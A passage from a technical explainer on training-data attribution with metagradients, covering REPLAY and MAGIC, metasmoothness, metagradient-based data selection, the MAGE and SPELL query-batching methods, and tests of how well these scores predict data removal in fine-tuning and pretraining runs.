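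The point on the diagonal that is most useful for predicting a deletion depends on the fraction of examples removed. If we drop 1% of the examples at random, the remaining sets lie near t = 0.99, where the slope is almost the same as at the full set, t = 1. If we drop half, they lie near t = 0.5. In the two-example case, the slope for example 1 is 14 at t = 1 but 17 at t = 0.5. A datamodel fitted to the results of retraining on random halves would estimate roughly the slope at t = 0.5. An influence function, even an exact one, describes only the slope at t = 1, so it should predict small deletions more easily than large ones.

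## How is a gradient taken through a whole training run, and what does it cost?

The methods in the previous section estimate the slope ∂f/∂w_i without differentiating the training run. The slope can also be computed directly, by treating training as one long calculation and differentiating through it. Each step takes the current parameters and a batch of weighted losses and produces new parameters, so the chain rule connects the query to every data weight, however many steps lie between them. The result, called the metagradient, is the exact slope for the run that took place, and it doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

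Researchers had already computed metagradients for small models, but large models required too much memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that avoids this problem, and used it on models with up to 2 billion parameters. MAGIC is REPLAY applied to data weights.

### Working backwards from the query

Let s_t be the state of training before step t. It contains the parameters θ_t and anything else that the optimizer keeps, such as running averages of past gradients. Training starts from a fixed state s_0 and ends at s_T. REPLAY first computes Δ_T, the gradient of the query with respect to the final state. It then repeats three operations for t = T − 1, T − 2 and so on down to 0:

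1. Recover the state s_t and the batch of examples that training used at that step.
2. Work out how the weight of each example in the batch affected the next state, and multiply by Δ_{t+1}. Add the result to that example's running total.
3. Work out how s_t itself affected the next state, and multiply by Δ_{t+1}. This gives Δ_t, the gradient of the query with respect to the earlier state.

After the last of these steps, each example's total is its metagradient. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η_t, the second and third operations are:

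contribution of example i at step t = −η_t Δ_{t+1} · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

Δ_t = Δ_{t+1} − η_t H_t Δ_{t+1}

H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss at θ_t, and again the calculation only needs its product with a vector.

Apart from its sign, the first formula looks almost the same as TracIn's, but REPLAY uses Δ_{t+1} in place of the query's gradient at step t. Δ_{t+1} accounts for the later steps that TracIn ignores. SOURCE approximates the same recursion segment by segment, while REPLAY uses the actual curvature at every step.

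### A training run of two steps

A model with one parameter is enough to show the whole procedure. The parameter θ starts at 0, and the training examples are x = 1 and x = 3. Example i has the loss ½w_i(θ − x_i)². Training takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.25, using both examples each time:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − 0.25[w_1(θ_t − 1) + w_2(θ_t − 3)]

With both weights at 1, θ moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The query is the final value of θ, so Δ_2 = 1.

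REPLAY begins with the second step, when θ was 1. The contribution of example 1 is −0.25(1 − 1) = 0, because θ already minimized that example's loss. The contribution of example 2 is −0.25(1 − 3) = 0.5. The second step also halves the effect of any earlier change in θ, because the derivative of θ_2 with respect to θ_1 is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so Δ_1 = 0.5.

At the first step θ was 0, so examples 1 and 2 raised it by 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying by Δ_1 gives 0.125 and 0.375. The totals are 0.125 for example 1 and 0.875 for example 2.

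The table compares these values with those from the other methods. A positive value means the example raises the final θ. The leave-one-out row therefore shows how much removing the example lowers θ, which is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed.

| Method | Example 1 (x = 1) | Example 2 (x = 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metagradient | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| True leave-one-out | 0.1875 | 1.0625 | 1.25 |
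| Influence function at the converged optimum | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Data Shapley with retraining | 0.3125 | 1.1875 | 1.5 |

For the rows that need retraining, θ ends at 1.3125 with example 2 alone, at 0.4375 with example 1 alone, and at 0 with neither. In-Run Data Shapley adds up each example's pushes on θ over the two steps, which are 0.25 and 0 for example 1, and 0.75 and 0.5 for example 2.

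The converged influence function gives example 1 the wrong sign for this run because it assumes that training continued until the loss stopped falling. θ would then have settled at 2, the average of the two examples, where extra weight on x = 1 pulls it down. In the actual run, θ was never above 1 when an update began, so example 1 either pushed it up or left it unchanged. Evaluating the formula at the true endpoint of 1.5 still gives example 1 a negative value (−0.25). The correct sign depends on how long training runs. With one more step, the metagradient of example 1 would turn negative, at −0.0625, and over many steps it would approach −0.5.

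Only the two Shapley rows add up to 1.5, the full distance θ moved, because both methods divide a total among the examples. The metagradients have a different sum because they measure small changes around the full training set. Their total of 1 is the rate at which θ would rise if both weights grew together, which here has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The converged values add up to 0, as they do at the minimum of any convex loss.

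The metagradient also falls short of the true leave-one-out values, by a third for example 1 and by 18% for example 2. It is an exact slope, but removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, and f curves over that range.

### Storing a few states instead of all of them

The difficult part of REPLAY is recovering the earlier states. Standard differentiation software stores the intermediate results of every operation, which Engstrom and colleagues note would take terabytes even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits. Storing only one state per step takes less space, but still too much for a large model. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, so at four bytes per number, one state of a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 24 gigabytes, and a thousand states would take about 24 terabytes.

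REPLAY saves a few states and recomputes the rest as needed. It splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then repeats training from the start of the last segment and splits that segment into k smaller ones in the same way. This continues until a segment is short enough for all its states to fit in memory. REPLAY works backwards through that segment, deletes its states, and moves on to the segment before it. This works only if every repetition of training is identical, which the fixed randomness of single-model attribution already ensures.

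For a training run of T steps, the scheme stores about k log_k T states at a time and takes the equivalent of about log_k T extra runs. With 1,024 steps, setting k to 2 requires storing about 20 states and repeating the equivalent of ten runs, while setting k to 32 requires storing about 64 states but repeating only two. Ilyas and Engstrom summarize the requirements as T + T log T training steps and memory for log T states, which omits k.

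Reversible learning, an alternative from 2015, runs the optimizer backwards, so it needs no saved states. Engstrom and colleagues decided against it because plain gradient descent isn't reversible and rounding errors build up.

Each backward step also takes longer than an ordinary training step. Each training update already uses a gradient, so REPLAY has to differentiate a gradient calculation, which takes two to three times as many operations as computing the gradient once. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needs higher numerical precision than developers normally use for large models, and fast routines such as FlashAttention had no equivalent for this kind of differentiation. Altogether, according to Ilyas and Engstrom, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

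### Why training has to be smooth

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite, and the rest generally did not help improve the model. The slope of a very jagged function gives little information about its value even a short distance away. A training procedure is metasmooth if doubling a small increase in an example's weight roughly doubles the resulting change in the query.

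Engstrom and colleagues test for metasmoothness with three training runs and no metagradients. They pick a random direction v in which to change the training setup and train once with no change, once with a small change hv and once with 2hv. Call the resulting parameters θ⁰, θ¹ and θ². For each parameter j, the test checks whether it moved in the same direction both times:

score = Σ_j (d_j / Σ_m d_m) · sign(θ¹_j − θ⁰_j) · sign(θ²_j − θ¹_j), where d_j = |θ²_j − θ⁰_j|

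A score of 1 means every parameter kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means every parameter reversed direction. Suppose a model has three parameters. The first goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.5, the second from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.7, and the third from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.7. The first two kept their direction and moved 0.5 and 0.3 overall. The third reversed direction and ended 0.2 from where it started, so the score is (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6.

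This is a rough measure. It looks in a single direction from a single starting point, and it ignores how far each parameter moved the first time compared with the second. A parameter that moves by 0.01 and then by 1 counts as perfectly smooth. Still, when Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to raise the loss of various CIFAR-10 networks, they had more success with the networks that had higher scores. (The setup they varied was the pixels of 1,000 training images, not the data weights.)

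To make a training procedure smoother, they try a fixed set of changes and keep the combination with the best score. For a small image network called ResNet-9, the most important changes were shrinking the network's final output and moving batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer, from after the activation function to before it. Widening the network and changing the batch size also mattered. In another experiment, they replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, with averaging.

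Adam needs its own adjustment because it divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradients. A square root has infinite slope at zero, so the metagradient can explode for any parameter whose gradients have been tiny. Adding a small constant inside the root prevents this. Engstrom and colleagues used 10⁻⁷ when fine-tuning a language model, which limits the slope to about 1,600. The constant needs tuning, because they found that a much larger one made training less smooth. A learning rate that was much too high or too low had the same effect.

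With these changes, the smoothest procedures in the CIFAR-10 experiments came close to the best accuracy, though the most accurate procedures were not always smooth. A bigger drawback for attribution is that the metagradient describes the altered procedure. If a company has already trained a model in the standard way, retraining a smooth version produces a different model, and the data scores computed from it may not apply to the original.

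In one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images so that the trained network would be less accurate. The altered images reduced the accuracy of a smooth network from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one point. The same images reduced the accuracy of a standard network from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage transferred to the standard network, but the attack had a very large effect, and the much smaller differences between ordinary examples might not transfer as well.

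Ilyas and Engstrom suggest the simpler fix of training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. They found this is enough to make the rest of training smooth. The scores then leave out the influence of anything the model learned during those first steps.

### Choosing data by following the metagradient

Metagradients can improve a training set as well as explain a model. Metagradient descent, a method from Engstrom and colleagues, adjusts whole-number counts c_i, the number of copies of example i in the training set, to minimize the loss on a target set.

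A whole number can't change by a tiny amount, so f has no slope with respect to the counts. The method gets around this by giving every example in the pool an extra weight z_i at one chosen step of training. All these weights are zero, so training proceeds as usual, but the metagradient g_i shows what would happen to the target loss if a little of example i were present at that step. This gives a score even to examples that aren't in the current training set. The method then picks a random share of the examples and updates their counts:

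c_i ← c_i − sign(g_i), with a minimum of 0

The method adds a copy of each example that would lower the loss and removes a copy of each one that would raise it. It then retrains the model on the new counts and repeats the process. The metagradient is exact only for an addition at the chosen step, so the method assumes that adding copies throughout training would change the loss in the same direction.

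Engstrom and colleagues tested metagradient descent on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants choose training data from a pool of 12.8 million image-text pairs. Everyone uses the same procedure to train the same model, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The score is the average over 38 tasks. About a fifth of the pool was no longer available online, but metagradient descent still beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten training on random data. It took the lead after only a few updates.

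The target set partly explains the result. For 27 of the 38 tasks, Engstrom and colleagues built it from spare examples of the same task. They kept these examples separate from the test data, so the result doesn't come from training on the test. But it shows how well the method works when the buyer of data already has good samples of the tasks the model will be used for, and buyers don't always have them.

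They also selected data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model from 2024, from a pool of 270,679 instructions and answers. They compared this with training on the whole pool and with LESS, the selection method that extends TracIn.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

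The BBH test has only 920 questions, so the gain of 1.5 points amounts to about 14 questions. The sampling error of a single accuracy score on a test that size is about 1.6 points, which makes the result weak evidence. The MMLU test has 18,721 questions, so the gain there is more reliable.

Overfitting limited both gains. The target sets had only 23 examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU, while the method adjusted a separate count for each of the 270,679 items in the pool. As the updates went on, the loss on the target examples fell further below the loss on other examples from the same tasks. The counts also don't apply to data outside the pool, which is one reason to train a value model that can score new examples.

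### Measuring many queries with few replays

Selecting data requires only one query, the average loss on the target set. Attribution often requires hundreds, such as the loss on each of 500 test images. REPLAY needs a new pass for each query because each starts from a different gradient. On CIFAR-10, one query takes MAGIC about 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, so 500 would take about 125 hours. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single query, but their running time barely rises with more queries. On those figures, MAGIC loses its speed advantage between 20 and 100 queries.

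Chen and colleagues reduce the cost by combining queries. Every operation in the backward pass is linear in the gradient that it starts from. Starting from twice the gradient of query A plus the gradient of query B therefore returns twice the scores of A plus the scores of B, for every training example. Let Y be a table with one row of scores per query. With k queries and any chosen coefficients z_1 to z_k, a single replay measures:

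z_1Y_1 + z_2Y_2 + … + z_kY_k

Fifty replays measure fifty such combinations. The method then estimates each query's row as the closest possible mixture of the fifty measured lists.

Finding the closest mixture also requires the dot product of each unknown row with each measured list. We can compute these dot products by running the differentiation forwards instead of backwards. The forward pass treats a measured list as a small change in the data weights and follows its effect through training to the final parameters. Multiplying that effect by the gradient of each query gives all 500 dot products at once. Each replay therefore needs a forward pass as well, which the budgets below don't count.

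The two algorithms that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026 choose the combinations differently. MAGE, which aims to recover the scores themselves, uses only the gradients of the queries at the final model. It replays the main directions of variation among these gradients, from largest to smallest, on the assumption that queries with similar gradients have similar scores.

SPELL is designed to improve the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For random deletions, a query's LDS is roughly proportional to the share of its row's length that the measured combinations capture. SPELL follows MAGE for the first ten replays at the budgets below. After that, it estimates the length of each row from what it has measured, divides each query by its row's estimated length, subtracts the directions that earlier replays have covered, and picks the largest direction that remains. A lower limit on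 the estimated lengths prevents one query with a badly underestimated length from dominating the choice of the next replay.

The two goals can differ widely. Suppose one query has a row of length 10 and nine others have rows of length 1, all in unrelated directions. Measuring only the large row leaves an error of √(9/109), or about 29% of the table's total length, which looks fairly good. But the other nine queries would have no usable prediction.

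Chen and colleagues tested both algorithms on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each experiment had 500 queries. For comparison, they computed the exact table with 500 replays, and they retrained 300 models on random subsets to measure the LDS. Each cell below gives the relative error in the scores (lower is better), followed by the LDS after removing 1% of the data (higher is better).

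| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | TinyStories, 50 replays | TinyStories, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.82 / 0.39 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.32 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| One query per replay | 0.92 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.95 / 0.27 | 0.88 / 0.41 |
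| Exact gradients (500 replays) | 0 / 0.91 | 0 / 0.91 | 0 / 0.995 | 0 / 0.995 |

Each algorithm did best at its own task. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, MAGE recovered the table with an error of 16%, but its LDS was 0.34, slightly worse than that of random combinations. A low average error in the scores therefore does not guarantee good predictions for most queries.

SPELL predicted best among the methods with modest compute needs, but with a fifth of the replays its LDS was only about half that of exact gradients. When the deletions grew to 5% of the data, SPELL's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.27 with 50 replays and 0.37 with 100. The LDS of exact gradients fell to 0.78, a decline that MAGIC's retraining tests also show. On TinyStories the larger deletions made almost no difference.

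A better choice of combinations would probably not close the gap. Chen and colleagues calculated the best combinations for SPELL's objective using the full table, which would not be available in practice. With 100 replays, these gave an LDS of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on TinyStories. The scores of 500 queries are too varied for 100 lists to capture. Replaying each query exactly is therefore better for someone who cares about 50 particular queries, while SPELL is better only when rough predictions for all 500 are more useful.

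### Preparing for queries that nobody has asked yet

REPLAY, MAGE and SPELL need the queries before the backward pass begins, so any later query takes another pass through the training run. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes doing the heavy computation once, in advance, and storing enough information to answer later queries quickly. The method's predictions are also not limited to linear ones.

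Gunn criticizes existing methods for predicting the effect of deletions by adding up the scores of single examples. The error becomes unacceptable after enough deletions, and extra computing time can't reduce it. Even if the sum works for random deletions, it may fail for a group of closely related examples. It also fails in the two-step run above, where removing both examples leaves θ at 0, but subtracting both metagradients from 1.5 predicts 0.5.

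The remedy is to keep the curvature of f as well as its slope. In the two-step run, replace the weight of example 2 with 1 − z and carry out training with z as an unknown. The first step gives θ_1 = 1 − 0.75z, and the second gives:

θ_2 = 1.5 − 0.875z − 0.1875z²

The coefficient of z is the metagradient with its sign reversed, and the z² term is the correction that a linear approximation omits. Setting z to 1 removes the example completely and gives 0.4375, the exact result of retraining without it. A longer run produces higher powers of z, so the method drops all powers above a chosen degree s.

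This calculation covers only the removal of example 2. To cover every possible deletion, Gunn changes all the weights at once, giving example i the weight 1 − zψ_i, where ψ is a random unit vector. Training runs k times, each with a different ψ, and each run produces a model whose parameters are polynomials in z. The stored polynomials don't depend on any query.

When a question arrives, it consists of a query φ and a set D of examples to delete. Applying φ to stored model j gives another polynomial, with coefficients q_{j,0}, q_{j,1} and so on up to q_{j,s}. Let a_j be the overlap between the random list ψ_j and the set D, which only requires looking up the entries for the deleted examples. The prediction is:

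f without D ≈ Σ_r C(n + r − 1, r) · average over j of (q_{j,r} · a_j^r)

Here r runs from 0 to s, and the binomial coefficient C(n + r − 1, r) corrects for the random directions being spread over n examples. Lists that align with D get more weight, and the effects of the other examples tend to cancel out. The random numbers have to be complex, because with real ones the average is wrong for powers above the first. The full method also replaces the simple average with a median of several group averages, which makes large errors much rarer.

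Gunn proves that the prediction can be as accurate as desired if f is stable, meaning that its higher-order coefficients shrink quickly enough. This condition applies to the query and the training procedure together. When it holds, the resources needed for training, storage and prediction each increase by a factor that grows roughly as log(1/δ)/ε², where ε sets the size of the allowed error and δ is the probability of exceeding it.

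That factor is large. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the settings in the proof require about 62,000 training runs, each slower than normal because it computes with polynomials. The error limit is ε times a number that depends on how sensitive the model is and how many examples are deleted. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, since the proof covers the worst case.

The method is also poorly suited to ranking single examples. If it keeps only the slope, then with k runs and n examples, the noise in one example's estimated score is about the norm of the full score vector divided by √k, while a typical score is that norm divided by √n. With 50,000 examples and 500 runs, the noise would be roughly ten times as large as a typical score. Deletions with a large effect on the query are much easier to detect.

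The experiments so far are tiny. Gunn trained microgpt, a minimal language model that learns to produce names, for 1,000 steps on one name at a time, with changes to Adam and the activation function similar to those that make training metasmooth. The coefficients shrank fast enough to satisfy the stability condition. Gunn then predicted the model's loss on the name "max" after deleting all 18 names that contained an x. Predictions made using 500 random lists were more accurate when they included second and third powers than when they used only a straight line.

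Retraining without those 18 names would have taken one run instead of 500, so the approach saves compute only if people ask many questions about the same model. Gunn describes the experiments as a proof of concept and did not measure how stability changes with model or dataset size. MAGE and SPELL, which have been used on larger models, take their forward pass from Gunn's work.

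## How accurately does that gradient predict the removal of data?

When training is short, the metagradient predicts the effect of removing a small random part of the data almost perfectly. The predictions get worse as more data are removed, and in a test on a full pretraining run they were close to useless.

### Random deletions from three models

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on one image classifier and two language models. In each case they deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order, and compared predicted and actual losses on individual test examples. The three settings were:

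- ResNet-9, trained from scratch for 12 passes through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 50 test images as queries.
- GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned for four passes through 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text, with 50 other passages as queries.
- Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on about 270,000 instructions and answers, with 32 MMLU questions as queries. Here they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.

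With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. TRAK and EK-FAC reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. For a randomly chosen query in each setting, MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones without any adjustment.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got a similar result. Bergson is an open-source data attribution library that includes the first public version of MAGIC. They copied the original settings except for the batch size, which Ilyas and Engstrom hadn't specified, and the constant inside Adam's square root. Across 50 queries and 400 retrained models, MAGIC had an average LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. Most of the gap between MAGIC and SOURCE probably comes from SOURCE's segment-by-segment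 approximation.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered biosecurity knowledge out of its training data. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from text on hazardous subjects, and scored every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC found tokens that mattered, but they didn't check whether it predicted the size of the effect or compare it with a method that needs less compute and might have found the same tokens.

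### Larger deletions

MAGIC's LDS falls as the removal fraction grows towards 20%, the largest that Ilyas and Engstrom tried. They attribute the fall to curvature, since the metagradient's linear approximation of f becomes less accurate as more weights drop to zero. They argue that MAGIC is in some sense the best possible linear method, because it is almost perfect when little data is removed and any linear method would be inaccurate when more is removed.

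The decline in LDS means that the straight line is wrong by different amounts for different subsets of the same size, because curvature that made every prediction too small by the same factor wouldn't lower the LDS. This is probably partly because removed examples interact, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. Removing 20% of CIFAR-10 instead of 1% increases the number of removed images from 500 to 10,000, but the number of pairs from about 125,000 to about 50 million.

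### Does the fixed seed favour MAGIC?

Ilyas and Engstrom compute MAGIC's scores from one training run and test them on models retrained with the same seed. TRAK and EK-FAC are meant to predict the average over seeds, so some of the apparent error in their predictions could come from responses to the data that are specific to one run, which no prediction of the average can capture.

The seed measurements by Vary and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. On their figures, a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation with single runs of about 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.85 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The limits are probably higher when all the retrained models share a seed, because any effect of the seed that is the same for every subset doesn't change the ranking. The older methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.39 in the GPT-2 rerun, well below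 both limits. The fixed seed may explain a good part of the gap on CIFAR-10, but it can't explain most of the gap on GPT-2. (Vary and colleagues removed half the data, so their figures are only a loose guide to deletions of 1%.)

Ilyas and Engstrom reply that predicting a single model is the harder task, since averaging perfect single-model predictions over many seeds would also predict the average perfectly. But they didn't test MAGIC by averaging its predictions over seeds. Each extra seed would take another three to five training runs' worth of compute per query, and the number of seeds needed depends on how similarly different runs respond to the same data.

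### A full pretraining run

The tests above used fine-tuning or a small image model that trains in minutes. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to language models that they trained from scratch, with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic, divided equally among four families:

- worked examples, which show every step in the same format as the test
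- isolated facts, such as "88 * 2 = 176"
- descriptions of a calculation in words
- short pieces of computer code that carry out a calculation

The test consisted of 200 problems that add and then multiply. The training text included problems that multiply and then add, but none in the test's order. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the test problems, so the researchers could watch the skill appear and knew which text might have taught it. They gave each block of 512 tokens one score, and the query was the loss on the answers to test problems.

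MAGIC failed on the full 30,518-step training run of an 86M model. The running gradient (Δ in the description of REPLAY) grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

The formula for the backward pass shows how such growth can arise. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies Δ by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The gradient therefore grows where the loss curves downwards (h is negative) or very sharply upwards (ηh is more than 2), and shrinks where it curves gently upwards. Adam adds further terms, but the pass is still a long chain of multiplications. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% per step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³, and growth of 0.5% by about 10⁶⁶. Both exceed the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can represent, which is about 3 × 10³⁸.

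Lee and colleagues then repeated the forward training exactly and clipped the running gradient, shrinking it whenever it exceeded a set length. Every score became finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another.

Clipping prevents the overflow but doesn't make f any closer to linear. A gradient of 10⁵³ implies that a tiny change early in training would have an enormous effect on the final loss. The real effect has to level off because the loss can only change so much, so the slope is of little use for predicting what happens when a block is removed completely. The clipped gradient is also no longer the true slope. Clipping shrinks it more for early steps than for late ones, which can change the order of the scores. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the linear prediction becomes less accurate over a long run.

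The evidence for this failure is fairly weak, because each of the two LDS figures comes from retraining on only 12 subsets. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The experiment shows that the clipped scores don't give the near-perfect predictions that MAGIC gave for short runs, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

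### Learning rate, run length and optimizer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied how these errors build up. They removed one example from a single update, ran the remaining updates, and measured the change in loss. They repeated this for 50 to 200 examples per model and calculated the rank correlation between the measured and predicted changes.

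The errors fall into three groups. Some arise because the formula doesn't match the way the model was trained, and some because the formula is only an approximation. The rest come from rounding and other hardware effects, and these turned out to be small.

The main mismatch was in the optimizer, because earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Under AdamW, removing an example also alters the two running averages of past gradients, which affect later updates. Deng and colleagues derived a formula called AdamW-influence, which tracks changes in both the averages and the parameters. The table shows the rank correlation between its predictions and the true effects of removal for models trained with AdamW.

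| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The older formula did better when the digit classifiers were trained with plain gradient descent instead, so the benefit comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. MAGIC avoids a mismatch because it differentiates the updates used in training.

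MAGIC does share the other main source of error, which is that the predictions are linear. Let e_t be the gap between the true and predicted change in the parameters at step t. Deng and colleagues show that it develops approximately as follows:

e_{t+1} = (I − A_t)e_t − r_t

The first term carries the old error forward, and A_t describes how the update responds to a change in the parameters. The second term, r_t, is the new error from treating this step as linear. Its size is proportional to the learning rate and grows with the square of how far the removal has already moved the parameters. A longer run gives these errors more time to accumulate.

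The experiments fit this account. AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the batch was used near the end of training. It did much worse on examples used earlier, even though the whole run on digits lasted only 78 steps.

The sum of the new errors can be estimated without retraining. In four tests on digits, each with 4,992 examples, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.89 with the true error. It could help users identify which scores to distrust, though nobody has yet tried it on a language model.

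The problem is probably smaller for MAGIC than these results suggest. AdamW-influence uses an approximate Hessian, and for the language models it tracks only a few hundred parameters at a time, so some of its error is unrelated to linearity. In the GPT-2 rerun, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98 with a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the highest rate that Deng and colleagues used for GPT-2. However, the two tests measure different things, and Deng and colleagues did not analyze MAGIC.

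They advise looking only a short way ahead. When they selected data during training, they scored each candidate by its predicted effect K steps later. On digits, the best K rose as the learning rate fell, as their analysis predicts: it was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. For Llama 3.2-1B, looking two steps ahead gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.886, compared with 1.957 for data selected with scores from a complete run. They had tuned K on validation data, which may account for part of this small advantage.

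### Short windows

Lee and colleagues also got much better results over short stretches of training. They trained a saved checkpoint for about 100 more steps and computed metagradients for those steps alone. To test the scores, they removed random sets of blocks, usually 1% of the total, and retrained from the same checkpoint.

| Model | Steps in window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
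| 152M | 100 | 512 | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86M | 25 | 512 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 86M | 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 86M | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86M | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Smaller batches also seemed to make the predictions less accurate, and the LDS fell to 0.08 with 64 blocks per step. But smaller batches mean more steps for the same amount of data, so the experiments can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. Overflow probably doesn't explain the failure at 400 steps, because at the growth rate measured in the full run, the gradient would only become about six times as large over 400 steps. Predictions can evidently fail long before the gradient overflows.

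The 152M results are the best supported, with 48 retrained subsets and eight queries for each of four windows. The median LDS was 0.99 for the window that started before the model could solve any of the 200 test problems, 0.86 for the one that started when it could solve 17, and 0.99 for the two that started when it could solve 89 and 174. All four windows come from a single parent run, so it's unclear whether the dip would recur in another run.

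The effects being predicted were very small. In the first window, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by less than a thousandth of its value. In the last window, the typical change was 0.000006, not far above the limit of numerical precision. The model's accuracy hardly changed within a window, so the scores explain small shifts in loss, not how the model went from failing the problems to solving them.

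A simpler method did not work, even on these short stretches. Lee and colleagues scored each block by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient at the starting checkpoint, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 over six windows, compared with 0.57–0.99 for MAGIC on the same subsets. Both methods' scores came from the same run, so the fixed seed can't explain the difference. The simpler method's scores looked sensible, ranking arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, and only retraining showed how poor they were. SOURCE and TrackStar, which might have done better, produced no scores within the computing budget.

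A window's scores leave out the effect of earlier training, which can be large. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86M model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved only 26. MAGIC predicted the effects of deleting data from the arithmetic phase almost perfectly for both models (LDS above 0.99), but those scores don't measure the benefit of pretraining on code.

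### From one run to another

Scores that were accurate for one run were almost useless for another. Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks with different batch sizes, optimizers and amounts of damping (the constant inside Adam's square root), and compared the rankings of blocks. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and from 0.00 to 0.08 between different seeds. The same block seems to have quite different effects in different runs. Inaccurate scores probably don't explain the low correlations, since windows with larger batches, another optimizer or damping had LDS values of 0.84–0.99 when tested on their own runs.

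These figures also show how much averaging over seeds could help. Suppose each run's scores are the sum of a part common to all runs and an unrelated part of its own. If the scores of two runs have a correlation of 0.08, the average over a huge number of runs would have a correlation of √0.08, or about 0.28, with any single run's scores. Averaging MAGIC's scores over 50 seeds would come fairly close to that long-run average (a correlation of about 0.9), but it would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs for each query. The averaged scores would still poorly predict which blocks will matter in the next run. The smaller seed effects for GPT-2 suggest that scores may agree more between runs that start from a well-trained network.

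Patterns among the families of data were much more consistent. Lee and colleagues counted how often each family appeared among the 5% most helpful and 5% most harmful blocks, relative to its share of the data. They also deleted each family in turn, trained on the remaining data for eight passes with three seeds, and counted how many test problems the model solved. The table gives their results for the 152M model, starting from the point where the skill first appeared. A value of 1 in the first two columns is what chance would give.

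| Data | Among most helpful 5% | Among most harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
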